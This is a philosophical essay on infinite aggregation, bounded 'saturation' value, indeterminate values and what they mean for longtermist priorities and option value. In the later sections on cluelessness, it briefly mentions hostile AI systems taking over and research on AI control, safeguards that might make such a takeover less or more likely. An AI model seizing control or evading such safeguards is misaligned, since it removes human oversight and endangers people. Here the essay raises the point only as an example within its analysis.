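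Most philosophers keep Pareto and restrict anonymity to rearrangements among finitely many people. These two principles are consistent, because a finite rearrangement that raises one person's welfare must lower someone else's. The usual axioms of mathematics imply that some complete rankings of endless sequences of generations satisfy both, but Luc Lauwers and William Zame independently proved that nobody can explicitly describe one. Tarsney and Wilkinson object that such a ranking would rest on infinitely many facts about what is better than what, with nothing to explain them.

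Askell obtained a stronger result by using a different impartiality requirement, that how two worlds compare should depend on the pattern of gains and losses between them, not on who gets which gain or loss. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) credits Askell with showing that this requirement and Pareto together rule out any complete ranking. A simple case that shows why has infinitely many red people, infinitely many blue and infinitely many green, where the colours are only labels.

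1. In world R the reds have a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. In world B* the blues have 1 and everyone else has 0.
2. If we exchange the reds and the blues, R becomes B* and B* becomes R. So neither can be better, and they must be equally good or incomparable.
3. Suppose they are equally good. Now raise one green person in R to 1, and call the result R+.
4. Between R+ and B* there are still infinitely many people who do better in the first, infinitely many who do better in the second, and infinitely many at 0 in both. The pattern has not changed, so R+ and B* are equally good too.
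5. Then R+ and R are equally good. But R+ is better for one person and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better.
6. So R and B* are not equally good, and must be incomparable.

This argument does not use addition, so a more sophisticated method of addition cannot avoid its conclusion without violating at least one of its premises. The worlds cannot be ranked even though each person's welfare is definite. Askell argues that this is true of most pairs of infinite worlds.

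### Counting outward

One way to resist is to let people's positions matter. Under expansionism, we pick a starting point, add up the value within some distance of it, and let the distance grow. One world is better than another if its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher, whichever starting point we choose. By this test, A is better than B, and R is better than B* if the reds live twice as densely as the blues.

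This gives many more answers, but it makes the value of a world depend on how tightly its inhabitants are packed. Moving a row of planets with happy inhabitants an inch closer together could outweigh adding any finite number of planets with miserable inhabitants.

Expansionism also conflicts with Pareto. In an example by James Cain, infinitely many immortal people stay in fixed places. A sphere a foot wide appears and grows by a foot a year. Everyone outside it is happy and everyone inside it suffers. At any moment only finitely many people suffer while infinitely many are happy, so the world seems excellent at every time. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so each person has a finite period of happiness followed by endless suffering. Swapping the happiness and the suffering would make the world better for every person but worse at every time. *Infinite aggregation* (Wilkinson 2020)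 counts by regions of space and time, because counting by persons leaves many realistic choices without a ranking. Someone who thinks that value matters only because it matters to someone will see this as a serious drawback.

Relativity causes a different problem, which Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* illustrates with a planet called Erid. Its civilisation will last for ever, producing happy lives at regular intervals. A visiting spacecraft would give the planet a tiny push without affecting anyone's life, so the pushed and unpushed worlds should be equally good. But the pushed planet drifts away from any starting point, so its later lives fall within our expanding regions slightly later, and the unpushed world counts as better.

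The inhabitants of the pushed planet could equally well regard themselves as at rest, and if they drew the regions from their own point of view, the pushed world would come out better. No experiment can determine who is at rest, and observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances, durations and even which events happen at the same time. If the verdict depended on the speed of the person judging, someone could improve a future by accelerating. If we instead required observers at every speed to agree, we could not compare even the two versions of Erid.

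Physicists have a measure of separation on which all observers agree, at least where gravity does not curve space and time:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²,

where the first three terms are differences in position and the last is a difference in time, in units that make the speed of light 1. Because of the minus sign, two events can be enormously far apart in both space and time and still have a separation near zero. A region of everything within a small separation of some point is therefore infinitely large, and may contain infinite value.

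Wilkinson's solution is to start counting from points in the decision-maker's past. The futures open to her differ only in places her signals could reach, and each region overlaps only a finite part of that area. Every running total of the differences is then finite, all observers agree on it, and the two versions of Erid come out equally good. In curved space and time, the method needs a more general measure of separation. Wilkinson expects it to work in nearly all realistic cases, but calls that speculation. Relativity therefore rules out the simplest way of counting outward, but probably not every way, and the objection about packing planets together remains.

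### More than one infinity

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, still adds up the welfare in each world but allows the total to be a hyperreal number. The hyperreals include many infinite numbers of different sizes. The running totals of world A are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord assigns that sequence the infinite number ω. The running totals of world B are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, which gives about ω/2. So A contains about twice as much welfare as B, and adding one unit to either world raises its total by exactly one.

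Some totals are harder to determine. If successive generations have welfare 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The sum then depends on a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which determines which infinite sets of steps count as "large". The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the set of odd-numbered steps counts as large, and −ω/2 if the set of even-numbered steps does. There are many ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify the kind that Ord needs.

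Ord therefore treats ultrafilters much like sharpenings, so a claim is determinately true only if it holds on all of them. It is indeterminate whether the alternating world is better than nothing, but giving one generation 7 more units determinately improves that world by 7.

The method also needs an order in which to add, and people, unlike generations, don't come in one. If we list the inhabitants of B so that two happy people come before each person at 0, the running totals grow faster and the same world is worth about 2ω/3. Ord's numbers depend on the order in which a population is listed, so they avoid the incomparability of R and B* only for someone who thinks that order matters.

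### Whether longtermism survives

When our choices predictably affect only finitely many lives, subtraction lets us ignore the infinitely many others, and the usual longtermist arguments still work. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that this holds even if Boltzmann brains keep appearing forever. Our choices may change which brains appear, but we have no idea how, so any particular brain is just as likely to exist under one option as under another.

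Efforts to secure humanity's survival are different, because they slightly raise the chance that our descendants will one day create infinitely many people. Suppose those people would certainly all have good lives. Raising the probability of their existence from 50% to 51% is then infinitely valuable, which strengthens the case for longtermism, at least for those who accept that such a tiny chance can outweigh every finite good. But Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe choices that their principles cannot decide:

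- The infinite population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Is it good to make its existence more likely?
- Our choice would not affect how likely such a population is, but would affect which people belong to it.
- Our choice would affect the population's institutions. Under one set, welfare levels alternate between 2 and 6, and under another, between 3 and 4.

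Counting outward would favour the first set of institutions in the last case, since its average is 4 and the other's is 3.5. But infinitely many people do better under each set than under the other, so someone who ranks worlds only by what happens to people may be unable to rank these two.

*Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) explores a further conflict, which arises from risk. Suppose an infinite population is divided into groups of 5, 25, 125 and so on, and a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, everyone in group n loses one unit of welfare and everyone in the group before it gains four. Each person is twice as likely to lose as to gain, but the gain is four times as large, so the gamble improves everyone's prospects. Yet it is certain to do more harm than good. If heads comes on the third toss, for example, 125 people lose one unit each and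 25 people gain four, a net loss of 25. We have to give up either the principle that what is better for each person is better overall or the principle that what is sure to turn out worse is worse. Hong and Russell show that many theories besides utilitarianism face the same choice.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite value will either leave the longtermist argument intact, perhaps with infinite stakes, or undermine it by making many options incomparable. The risk of incomparability is greatest for the decisions longtermists care about most, because a policy to prevent extinction might predictably affect infinitely many people, while a choice of breakfast probably would not. They still find the standard additive view more plausible than alternatives such as discounting later welfare, but admit that nobody yet knows how to extend it correctly to infinite cases.

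### Variety in a finite universe

Pareto and anonymity also lead to a conclusion that many people dislike even when the population is huge but finite. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, begins with a vast population whose lives are all excellent and all different. If everyone is raised to the welfare level of the best-off person, the result is better by Pareto. If everyone is then replaced with an exact copy of that person, the number of people at each level stays the same, so the result is no worse under a form of anonymity that depends only on those numbers. A universe of identical lives is therefore better than the original, varied one.

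MacAskill rejects the conclusion, and therefore both principles in their unrestricted form. Kent's work on replication suggested that anyone who discounts copies needs a measure of how similar two lives are. The Saturation View proposes a detailed way to use such a measure. It places every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. The first few experiences in an area brighten it greatly, and later ones add less and less.

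In symbols, suppose experience i has type tᵢ and positive welfare uᵢ. The intensity of light at a point s is

I⁺(s) = Σ uᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s),

where σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to zero beyond a certain distance. A second sum, I⁻(s), does the same for bad experiences, using the size of their negative welfare. The value of a world is then

V = ∫ C(s) × [φ(I⁺(s)) − φ(I⁻(s))] ds.

The function φ turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises more and more slowly, and approaches 1 without passing it. C(s) is the most value that point s can contribute. The total of C(s) over the whole map is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

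MacAskill illustrates the view with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The central type contains only experiences that are barely good or barely bad. Any other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, and a cell with intensity x has brightness x/(x + 1). Suppose a world has 54 units of welfare, all from copies of one experience in the middle of a side. They light six cells with an intensity of 9 each, so the world's value is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 5.9, and no number could raise it to 6. Dividing the original 54 units equally among the eight outer types would give a value of about 7.6.

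On this view, a second copy of a good life need not be nearly worthless. MacAskill prefers a version in which brightness grows almost in proportion to welfare until there are vast numbers of near-duplicates. If it took trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the limit, the billion-run machine would count almost in full. The view would then differ from simple addition only for the largest futures.

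Because value has a limit, the view can also give infinite worlds finite values, although its formal definition covers only worlds with finitely many experiences. Infinitely many copies of one happy life would light one area of the map completely, and adding a few very different happy lives elsewhere on the map would make that world better. But if the universe is infinite and contains every kind of life, the whole map may already be lit, in which case nothing we do could improve the universe. MacAskill leans towards using hyperreal numbers to measure intensity, so that each new experience still makes an infinitesimal difference. Ending a famine would then improve the world, but by less than any positive real number, so this does little to avoid the paralysis Bostrom describes.

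MacAskill thinks the strongest objection concerns suffering. If bad experiences saturate in the same way as good ones, adding a trillion similar lives of agony to a world that already contains enough agony makes it almost no worse, and one barely good life of a new kind could make up for them. If only good experiences saturate, this problem disappears. But then a future can be bad without limit and cannot be correspondingly good, so a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia.

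The choice of map is another difficulty. The view avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map, however many there are. MacAskill suggests some independent reasons for this assumption, but also allows that we may draw the map to fit our considered moral judgments. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the view for relying on its designers' intuitions instead of independent facts.

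That reliance matters most for unfamiliar minds. We have some sense of how joy differs from awe, and could use it to draw the human part of the map. We have no such sense of experiences no human has had, but we would need to know how much of the map they occupy. Suppose one future fully lights only the human part, and another fully lights only an equally well-defined posthuman part. If the human part has 40% of the map's total value and the posthuman part has 60%, the posthuman future is 50% better. On a map with the shares reversed, the human future would be better, even though the two maps could agree about every comparison between human lives.

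## What happens to longtermist priorities if some futures have no settled value?

Suppose both maps are admissible, so it is indeterminate whether the human or the posthuman future is better. A foundation with a billion dollars still has to decide how to spend it. It can only choose between acts that make various futures more or less likely, and some of those acts may be better whichever map it uses.

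### A rule for acting on unsettled values

An act can have a different expected value on each sharpening. One act is determinately better than another if its expected value is higher on every sharpening. Greaves and MacAskill describe a rule of this form for people who cannot narrow their probabilities and values down to a single set.

Suppose extinction is worth 0. A familiar future, whose people are much like us, is worth 10 on every sharpening. An exotic future full of merging digital minds is worth 100, 0 or −20, depending on the sharpening. A permanent tyranny that tortures human beings is worth −50 on every sharpening.

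We could spend the money on raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If survivors are equally likely to reach the familiar and the exotic future, and E is the exotic future's value, the gain is

0.01 × (½ × 10 + ½ × E) = 0.05 + 0.005E.

Or we could move one point of probability from the tyranny to the familiar future, which gains 0.01 × (10 + 50) = 0.6.

| | Exotic future worth 100 | Worth 0 | Worth −20 |
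|---|---|---|---|
| Raise survival by one point | +0.55 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Move one point from tyranny to the familiar future | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

It is unsettled whether raising the chance of survival does any good. Preventing the tyranny is determinately better than doing nothing and, by a small margin, determinately better than raising the chance of survival. If the exotic future were worth 120 on some sharpening, raising the chance of survival would gain 0.65 on that sharpening, and neither act would be determinately better than the other.

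Predictions can sometimes determine which option is better even when some values remain unsettled. If survivors had only a 30% chance of reaching the exotic future, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would increase expected value by 0.01 × (7 − 6) = 0.01 even on the worst sharpening. In this example, survival is determinately good whenever the chance of reaching the exotic future is below one third.

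### Rival rules

A foundation that dislikes leaving choices unranked could average over the sharpenings, as if it were uncertain which one was correct. But the weights are not probabilities of anything, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. With equal weights, raising survival gains about 0.18 on average. With weights of 10%, 20% and 70%, in the order of the table, it gains 0.03. If we keep those weights but choose units so that the best future on each sharpening is worth 100, the three effects become +0.55, +0.5 and −0.5, and the average is about −0.2, even though every sharpening ranks the options as before. The rule that requires agreement gives the same verdict in either set of units because it never adds numbers from different sharpenings.

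MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse run into this problem when they average over moral theories a person is unsure about. They compare a cautious option, which gives a 90% chance of a very pleasant but modest future, with an ambitious one, which gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If they set the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future to be the same for every theory, the cautious option wins easily. If they instead make each theory's values vary equally widely across possible outcomes, it wins narrowly. A third method, which matches theories in pairs wherever they seem to agree, strongly favours the ambitious option.

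DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, rejects averaging several sets of numbers because it brings back the arbitrary precision that people gave up when they allowed more than one set.

Another rule is to set unsettled effects aside and act on the rest. If we ignore the exotic future, raising the chance of survival gains 0.05 from the familiar one, so the rule recommends it. But this result depends on how we divide up the effects. If we treat "a higher chance of a surviving civilisation" as one effect, its value is unsettled, and setting it aside leaves nothing to act on. The rule also seems reckless, because it would recommend raising the chance of survival even if the exotic future were worth 100 on one sharpening and −1,000 on another.

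The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some hard choices are between options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, but they don't seem to have been equally creative either. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a hopeless sculptor, whom Mozart clearly surpasses, improving in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. She argues that no tiny step could make the sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. A critic can reply that many tiny steps may together make a difference that no single step seems to make, just as removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does.

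If two careers are on a par, a person can choose either without making a mistake, and Chang thinks that committing to one can give her a reason to prefer it. This is good advice for the young woman deciding between nursing and the cello, but it is less helpful to a foundation, because the foundation's commitment would bind billions of people who had not made it. Parity also doesn't settle whether survival is good, because the exotic future might be on a par with extinction as well as with the familiar future.

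Any rule that leaves options unranked causes a problem when choices come in sequence. A civilisation on course for a slightly improved familiar future, worth 11, might switch to the exotic future, since neither is determinately better. Later it might switch to the ordinary familiar future, worth 10, for the same reason. It would then have made itself determinately worse off through two permissible steps. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that this objection relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what we should do next cannot depend on the options we gave up earlier. A civilisation that remembered giving up the future worth 11 could refuse the second switch.

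Caspar Hare found a different puzzle. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two plans leads to the familiar future and which to the exotic one, but nobody knows the result. Someone then adds a benefit worth 1 to the first plan. Its expected value now exceeds the second plan's by 1 on every sharpening, so the rule recommends it, even though anyone who learned which plan led where would find neither determinately better. We have to decide whether to follow the rule or defer to what we would think if we knew more. I don't expect many longtermists to turn down the extra benefit.

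### How narrow is the target?

MacAskill's case for improving futures in which humanity survives depends on the claim that likely futures fall far short of the best one. He and Moorhouse defend this claim in *No Easy Eutopia*, arguing that unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes, very few of the futures we might reach would be even half as good as the best feasible one.

They start with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in abundance and can do almost anything that harms no one else. There is no war and hardly any suffering, and nature has recovered. This society could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never noticed, even though most people would expect it to be nearly as good as a future could get. The inhabitants might own digital workers who enjoy their work but could have had far better lives. If they gave digital beings the vote instead,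 those beings might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. If total welfare is what matters, a society that stays in one solar system misses almost all the welfare it could have created.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, while the top 0.1% of futures score 0.48 or more. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that, 0.24.

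This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average, at least half of all futures would be half as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain, which may ruin most of it. That is plausible for human beings, but it is weaker evidence about how the factors combine for minds that lack our moods, or about whether there is a settled way to combine them.

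They also classify moral views as "fussy" if they imply that mostly great futures are unlikely without deliberate effort, and "easygoing" if they imply that such futures are likely. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. For a mostly great future, people would also have to use nearly all those resources in close to the best way, and the best uses may be far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about posthuman experience.

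Views on which value has an upper limit sound more easygoing, but the details matter:

- *The limit applies to the whole universe.* The universe probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A curve looks almost straight over such a small stretch, so in practice value still grows in proportion to resources.
- *The limit applies to the difference humanity makes, with good and bad things counted separately.* Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get more than halfway to the limit on good things. If bad things work the same way, one star system's worth of them cancels most of the good in a civilisation of 10²² stars.
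- *The limit applies to the difference humanity makes, after subtracting the bad from the good.* This view is easygoing. But imagine a million galaxies of misery that other galaxies of happiness exactly balance. Adding a single common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

### What the percentages assume

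Moorhouse and MacAskill define their percentages by comparing gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best one and extinction. This method gives every future a number only if any two prospects can be ranked and the rankings satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. They call the first condition "a very substantive assumption" and leave it to further work. They mention Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete rankings still allow us to say that one thing is, say, twice as good as another, but they set such rankings aside.

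In the worked example, the familiar future is 10% as good as the best future on one sharpening and is the best future on the other two. The average surviving future has 55%, 50% or −50% of the best future's value, depending on the sharpening. So we have no single percentage to put into the calculation that made improving the future 36 times as important as ensuring survival.

The thesis that near-best futures are rare could still be determinately true. If every sharpening is fussy, each one counts only a narrow set of futures as near-best, so the thesis holds on all of them. But these sets need not overlap. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. If values are unsettled, the crew might have several equally correct charts that place the island in different oceans. They would know the island was hard to reach but have no single course to follow.

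The argument for making futures better is stronger than the argument for making any particular one more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from the exotic future to the familiar one changes expected value by −0.9, +0.1 or +0.3, depending on the sharpening. Making the familiar future better raises expected value on every sharpening.

### Should survival come first?

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical case where following this rule would be a mistake. Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would make the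 future permanently 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because the rule includes the gain of 1 from survival but not the loss of 5 in quality.

Maxipok would be a safe guide if futures were dichotomous, with nearly all of them either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever we did. The paper considers three reasons to believe this:

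- *Any decent civilisation will eventually become a near-best one.* An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in order not to be persuaded.
- *Value has a low upper limit, so most survivors get close to it.* The paper argues that badness has no such limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously in value. On such a view, even a tiny chance of the worst futures could make survival bad in expectation.
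- *The best use of resources is over a thousand times better than other likely uses.* A future would then be worth little unless people pursued that use. The paper is agnostic about this. Some people report moments of extraordinary joy, but our sensations usually grow much more slowly than whatever causes them.

Even if the last claim is true, groups with different values might divide up space. If one group controlled 30% of the resources and used them perfectly, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, which is neither high nor close to zero. This is a strong objection to Maxipok because it requires only that people keep disagreeing.

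Unsettled values cause a further problem for Maxipok, the rule "maximise the chance of an OK outcome". A future that contains only digital minds might be a triumph on one sharpening of our concept of value and an existential catastrophe on another. Maxipok would then have conflicting implications for whether to bring it about.

They also weaken the paper's own example, which assumes that freedom and diversity make the future better. Suppose that on one sharpening, freedom and diversity mostly lead to exotic futures with little value, so that the world government would make the future 2% better. The government would then gain 3 points on that sharpening and lose 4 on the original one. Neither choice would be determinately better, and a policy of improving quality would have the same problem as a policy of maximising survival.

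### Not knowing whether the future is good

Kruus raises a different doubt in *Axiological Cluelessness*. Arguments for preventing extinction usually assume that future lives will be good on average for millions of years, but forecasters struggle to predict politics or economic growth ten years ahead. Kruus argues that if we are completely ignorant of the distant future's value, we should give every utopia the same probability as a corresponding dystopia, which makes the expected value of that future zero.

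Kruus illustrates this with an earlier estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe this century by 1%. The original calculation assumed that extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ years of good life. On five of its six estimates, the programme saved a year of life for less than the $100 that the best global health charities need. If the distant future counts for nothing, extinction would mean losing only the remaining years of people alive today, about 8 billion × 50 = 4 × 10¹¹. The programme is then cheaper per year of life saved than the charities on only one of the six estimates.

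But a small amount of evidence can change this result. According to Kruus, the programme beats the charities on four of the six estimates if we think there is a 50.1% chance that the years it saves would be mostly good. Our evidence seems unlikely to be so evenly balanced that we can't justify even that small a departure from 50%.

Kruus's argument treats the value of the future as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, so a little evidence in favour of good futures can change the verdict. If the quantity has no settled value, the same evidence may make no difference. In the worked example, if we reduce the chance of the exotic future from 50% to 49%, raising survival still loses 0.047 on the worst sharpening. The chance has to fall below one third before the sign is settled.

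### Futures nobody has described

DiGiovanni argues that our ignorance does not balance out in the way Kruus suggests. In the essay on cluelessness, the argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
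3. Our understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

If the premises are true, no act is better than any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni holds that we would still have reasons to be honest and compassionate.

The argument depends most on the third premise. DiGiovanni supports it with the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. The campaign could prevent terrible cruelty, but it could also help hostile AI systems take over by winning them sympathy. Noticing this danger should change our view of the possibilities we haven't thought of, but it is unclear in which direction or by how much. The possibilities that occur to us are also a biased sample. People who like to act, for example, may more readily think of ways that acting would help.

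DiGiovanni also works through an example about AI control, safeguards that prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. Research on control might make a permanent takeover by such systems two percentage points less likely, or one point more likely, perhaps because companies become complacent. DiGiovanni calls these numbers wild guesses and says we have no grounds for a narrower range. Whether the research does good or harm depends on how we fill in the numbers.

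We may not know whether the outcome we are aiming for is better, or we may not know whether our efforts will make it more likely. Trying to prevent the tyranny in the worked example avoids only the first problem, because tyranny is terrible on every sharpening. If our efforts could change its probability by anything from a one-point reduction to a half-point increase, their effect would still range from +0.6 to −0.3.

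Unawareness is a kind of ignorance, so it differs from unsettled value, but the two problems compound. If we face both, an act has to be better than its alternatives on every combination of reasonable probabilities and admissible values.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss unawareness by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages. These people could not have foreseen the importance of science, and might have thought that the best way to improve the future was to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may be in a similar position but do not think we need a new theory of rational choice. They make three points:

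- Leaving details out of a model is like lacking any other information. It may lead us to a worse decision, but not to an irrational one.
- We can add a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", to the model.
- There may be better options that have not occurred to us, but that does not stop us from comparing the ones that have.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that we have to assign the catch-all a value before we can use it, and any precise value would be arbitrary. The objection seems right when the unknown possibilities could reverse the verdict. It matters less for decisions we understand well. For example, we don't need to model the unknown before eating a sandwich.

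Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the relevant numbers are as uncertain as critics suggest. Suppose the expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars would reduce that chance by a relative 0.001%. Spending on AI safety would then save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives per billion dollars, or 0.001 lives per $100. Buying bednets to prevent malaria would save more, but they think it would be unreasonable to set all three numbers this low. They also doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would include this combination, though they admit this is less clear.

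DiGiovanni replies that the range should extend below zero because the work might backfire. Unsettled values are another reason to extend it. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation counts every additional life as a benefit, but on some sharpenings, additional lives in an exotic future might not be a benefit.

Longtermists' best response is that their view does not depend on survival being good. If an AI system took over and settled the stars, there would be a vast population whether or not humanity survived, and we could still try to make its lives better. This response helps when we know what would be better for that population. But choosing between a civilisation of unfamiliar digital minds and one of human beings is again choosing between an exotic future and a familiar one, and it is unsettled which is better.

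DiGiovanni's argument has drawn two objections. *The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that it is unclear when our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni proposes that this happens when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* rejects the demand for a verdict about the whole cosmos and argues that we should begin with the reasons for and against particular actions.

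### Which priorities remain

Unsettled values do not affect all longtermist work equally. Suppose the familiar future has a 40% chance of coming about. Three more policies then compare as follows:

| | Exotic future worth 100 | Worth 0 | Worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the familiar future from 10 to 11 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Move one point from the exotic to the familiar future | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
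| Help people now, with no long-run effects | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Averting terrible futures has the strongest claim to priority, because it needs the least agreement about value. Replacing a future is an improvement if the replacement is better on every sharpening, even if the original is not bad on every one. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the victims of a digital tyranny feel anything, so that the tyranny is worth either −50 or 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from the tyranny to the familiar future, which is worth 10, gains either 0.6 or 0.1. The practical difficulty is finding an intervention that works. MacAskill observes that many people who try to prevent astronomical suffering have concluded that they are clueless about how to do it, and Kruus warns that focusing on these risks may mean relying on tiny probabilities.

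This is not an argument for causing extinction. Extinction would be better than the tyranny on every sharpening, but ending humanity would also prevent the familiar future and perhaps a wonderful exotic one. It would kill everyone alive too, which most moral views forbid whatever the expected value.

Survival remains a settled priority if most of the futures that survivors might reach are good on every sharpening, or if the doubtful ones are unlikely. Otherwise, its long-run value is unsettled. Some longtermists would still support it for its option value, since wiser successors might answer questions we cannot. Preventing extinction also clearly benefits people alive today, but their remaining 4 × 10¹¹ years of life are only 1/25,000 of the 10¹⁶ years in the original estimate. If the long-run effects could be bad on a scale comparable to that estimate, this benefit is too small to settle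 whether preventing extinction is good overall, though it counts in full for anyone who sets those effects aside.

Among efforts to improve the quality of the future, reducing cruelty or needless misery in a human society should count as an improvement on any sharpening of our concept of value, and the effects may last very long if institutions become locked in. The value of steering civilisation towards or away from posthuman life is unsettled, however large the difference it would make. The same is true of many decisions about digital minds, except where we can help them without giving up anything else of value.

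Near-term work has the smallest benefit in the table, but it is neither determinately better nor determinately worse than raising the chance of survival. The table also favors near-term work by assuming that it has no long-run effects. Saving children from malaria changes who is born for centuries afterwards, and it might slightly change the chance of reaching an exotic future. A donor who cares only about helping the children can set those effects aside, but one who claims that bednets do more good than anything else, counting all their consequences, faces the same unsettled values as the longtermist.

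## Does survival let wiser successors settle the question?

Someone who cannot tell whether humanity's long-run future would be good may still want humanity to survive, because later generations might find out. If they learn that it would be bad, they can change course, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Longtermists call this the option-value argument, since it appeals to the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known:

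1. We do not know whether the long-run future would be good if humanity survived.
2. Our successors will probably know more about this than we do.
3. If humanity survives, they can act on what they learn. If it dies out, nobody can.
4. So we have a reason to prevent extinction even if our best guess is that the future would be bad.

Bostrom gave a version of the argument in 2013. He wrote that if we are "profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims", we should try to ensure that future humanity will be powerful and inclined to use its power wisely, which means preventing any existential catastrophe.

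MacAskill imagines someone who is 80% confident that adding people to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is equally good. If 2 × 10¹⁴ people are still to come, extinction seems better in expectation. But suppose 300 years of research would settle the matter. Waiting adds 3 × 10¹⁰ people, for an expected harm of 0.8 × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 2.4 × 10¹⁰, counting each life as one unit. It also brings a 20% chance of learning that the remaining lives are worth having, for an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³, which is more than 1,600 times the expected harm.

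### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists first worked out this reasoning for wild land. A valley left alone this year is still available for a dam next year, but nobody can restore a valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. A planner who ignores the chance to learn picks whichever use of the valley has the higher expected benefit. A planner who waits and learns gets whichever benefit turns out to be higher. The option value is the difference:

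E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]).

This value is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still do what she would have done anyway. It is zero if she learns nothing that could change her choice. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information.

Suppose a civilisation can expand irreversibly across the galaxy, and that expansion is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Expanding now has an expected value of 10. A civilisation that first learned for certain which value was correct would expand only in the good case, for an expected value of 50, so the option to wait is worth 40.

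Now suppose that waiting costs 5 and leaves the choice to successors, who choose rightly with probability q whichever answer is true. Waiting is then worth

½ × 100q − ½ × 80(1 − q) − 5 = 90q − 45.

This is better than expanding now only if q is more than about 0.61. Because extinction rules out expansion, extinction is worth 0 here if we leave aside the people alive today. Survival under these successors is therefore better than extinction only if q is more than one half.

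Fisher's option value can't be negative, because in his model the person who learns also makes the choice, but 90q − 45 can be. An example from *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, shows the difference. Jonny can rent an ice-cream stall for $10. He will take in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and each is equally likely, so his expected profit is $15. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would raise it to $17.50. One who is right 80% of the time would be worth nothing to him, and he should ignore anyone less reliable. We can't ignore unreliable successors in the same way, because they will make the choice.

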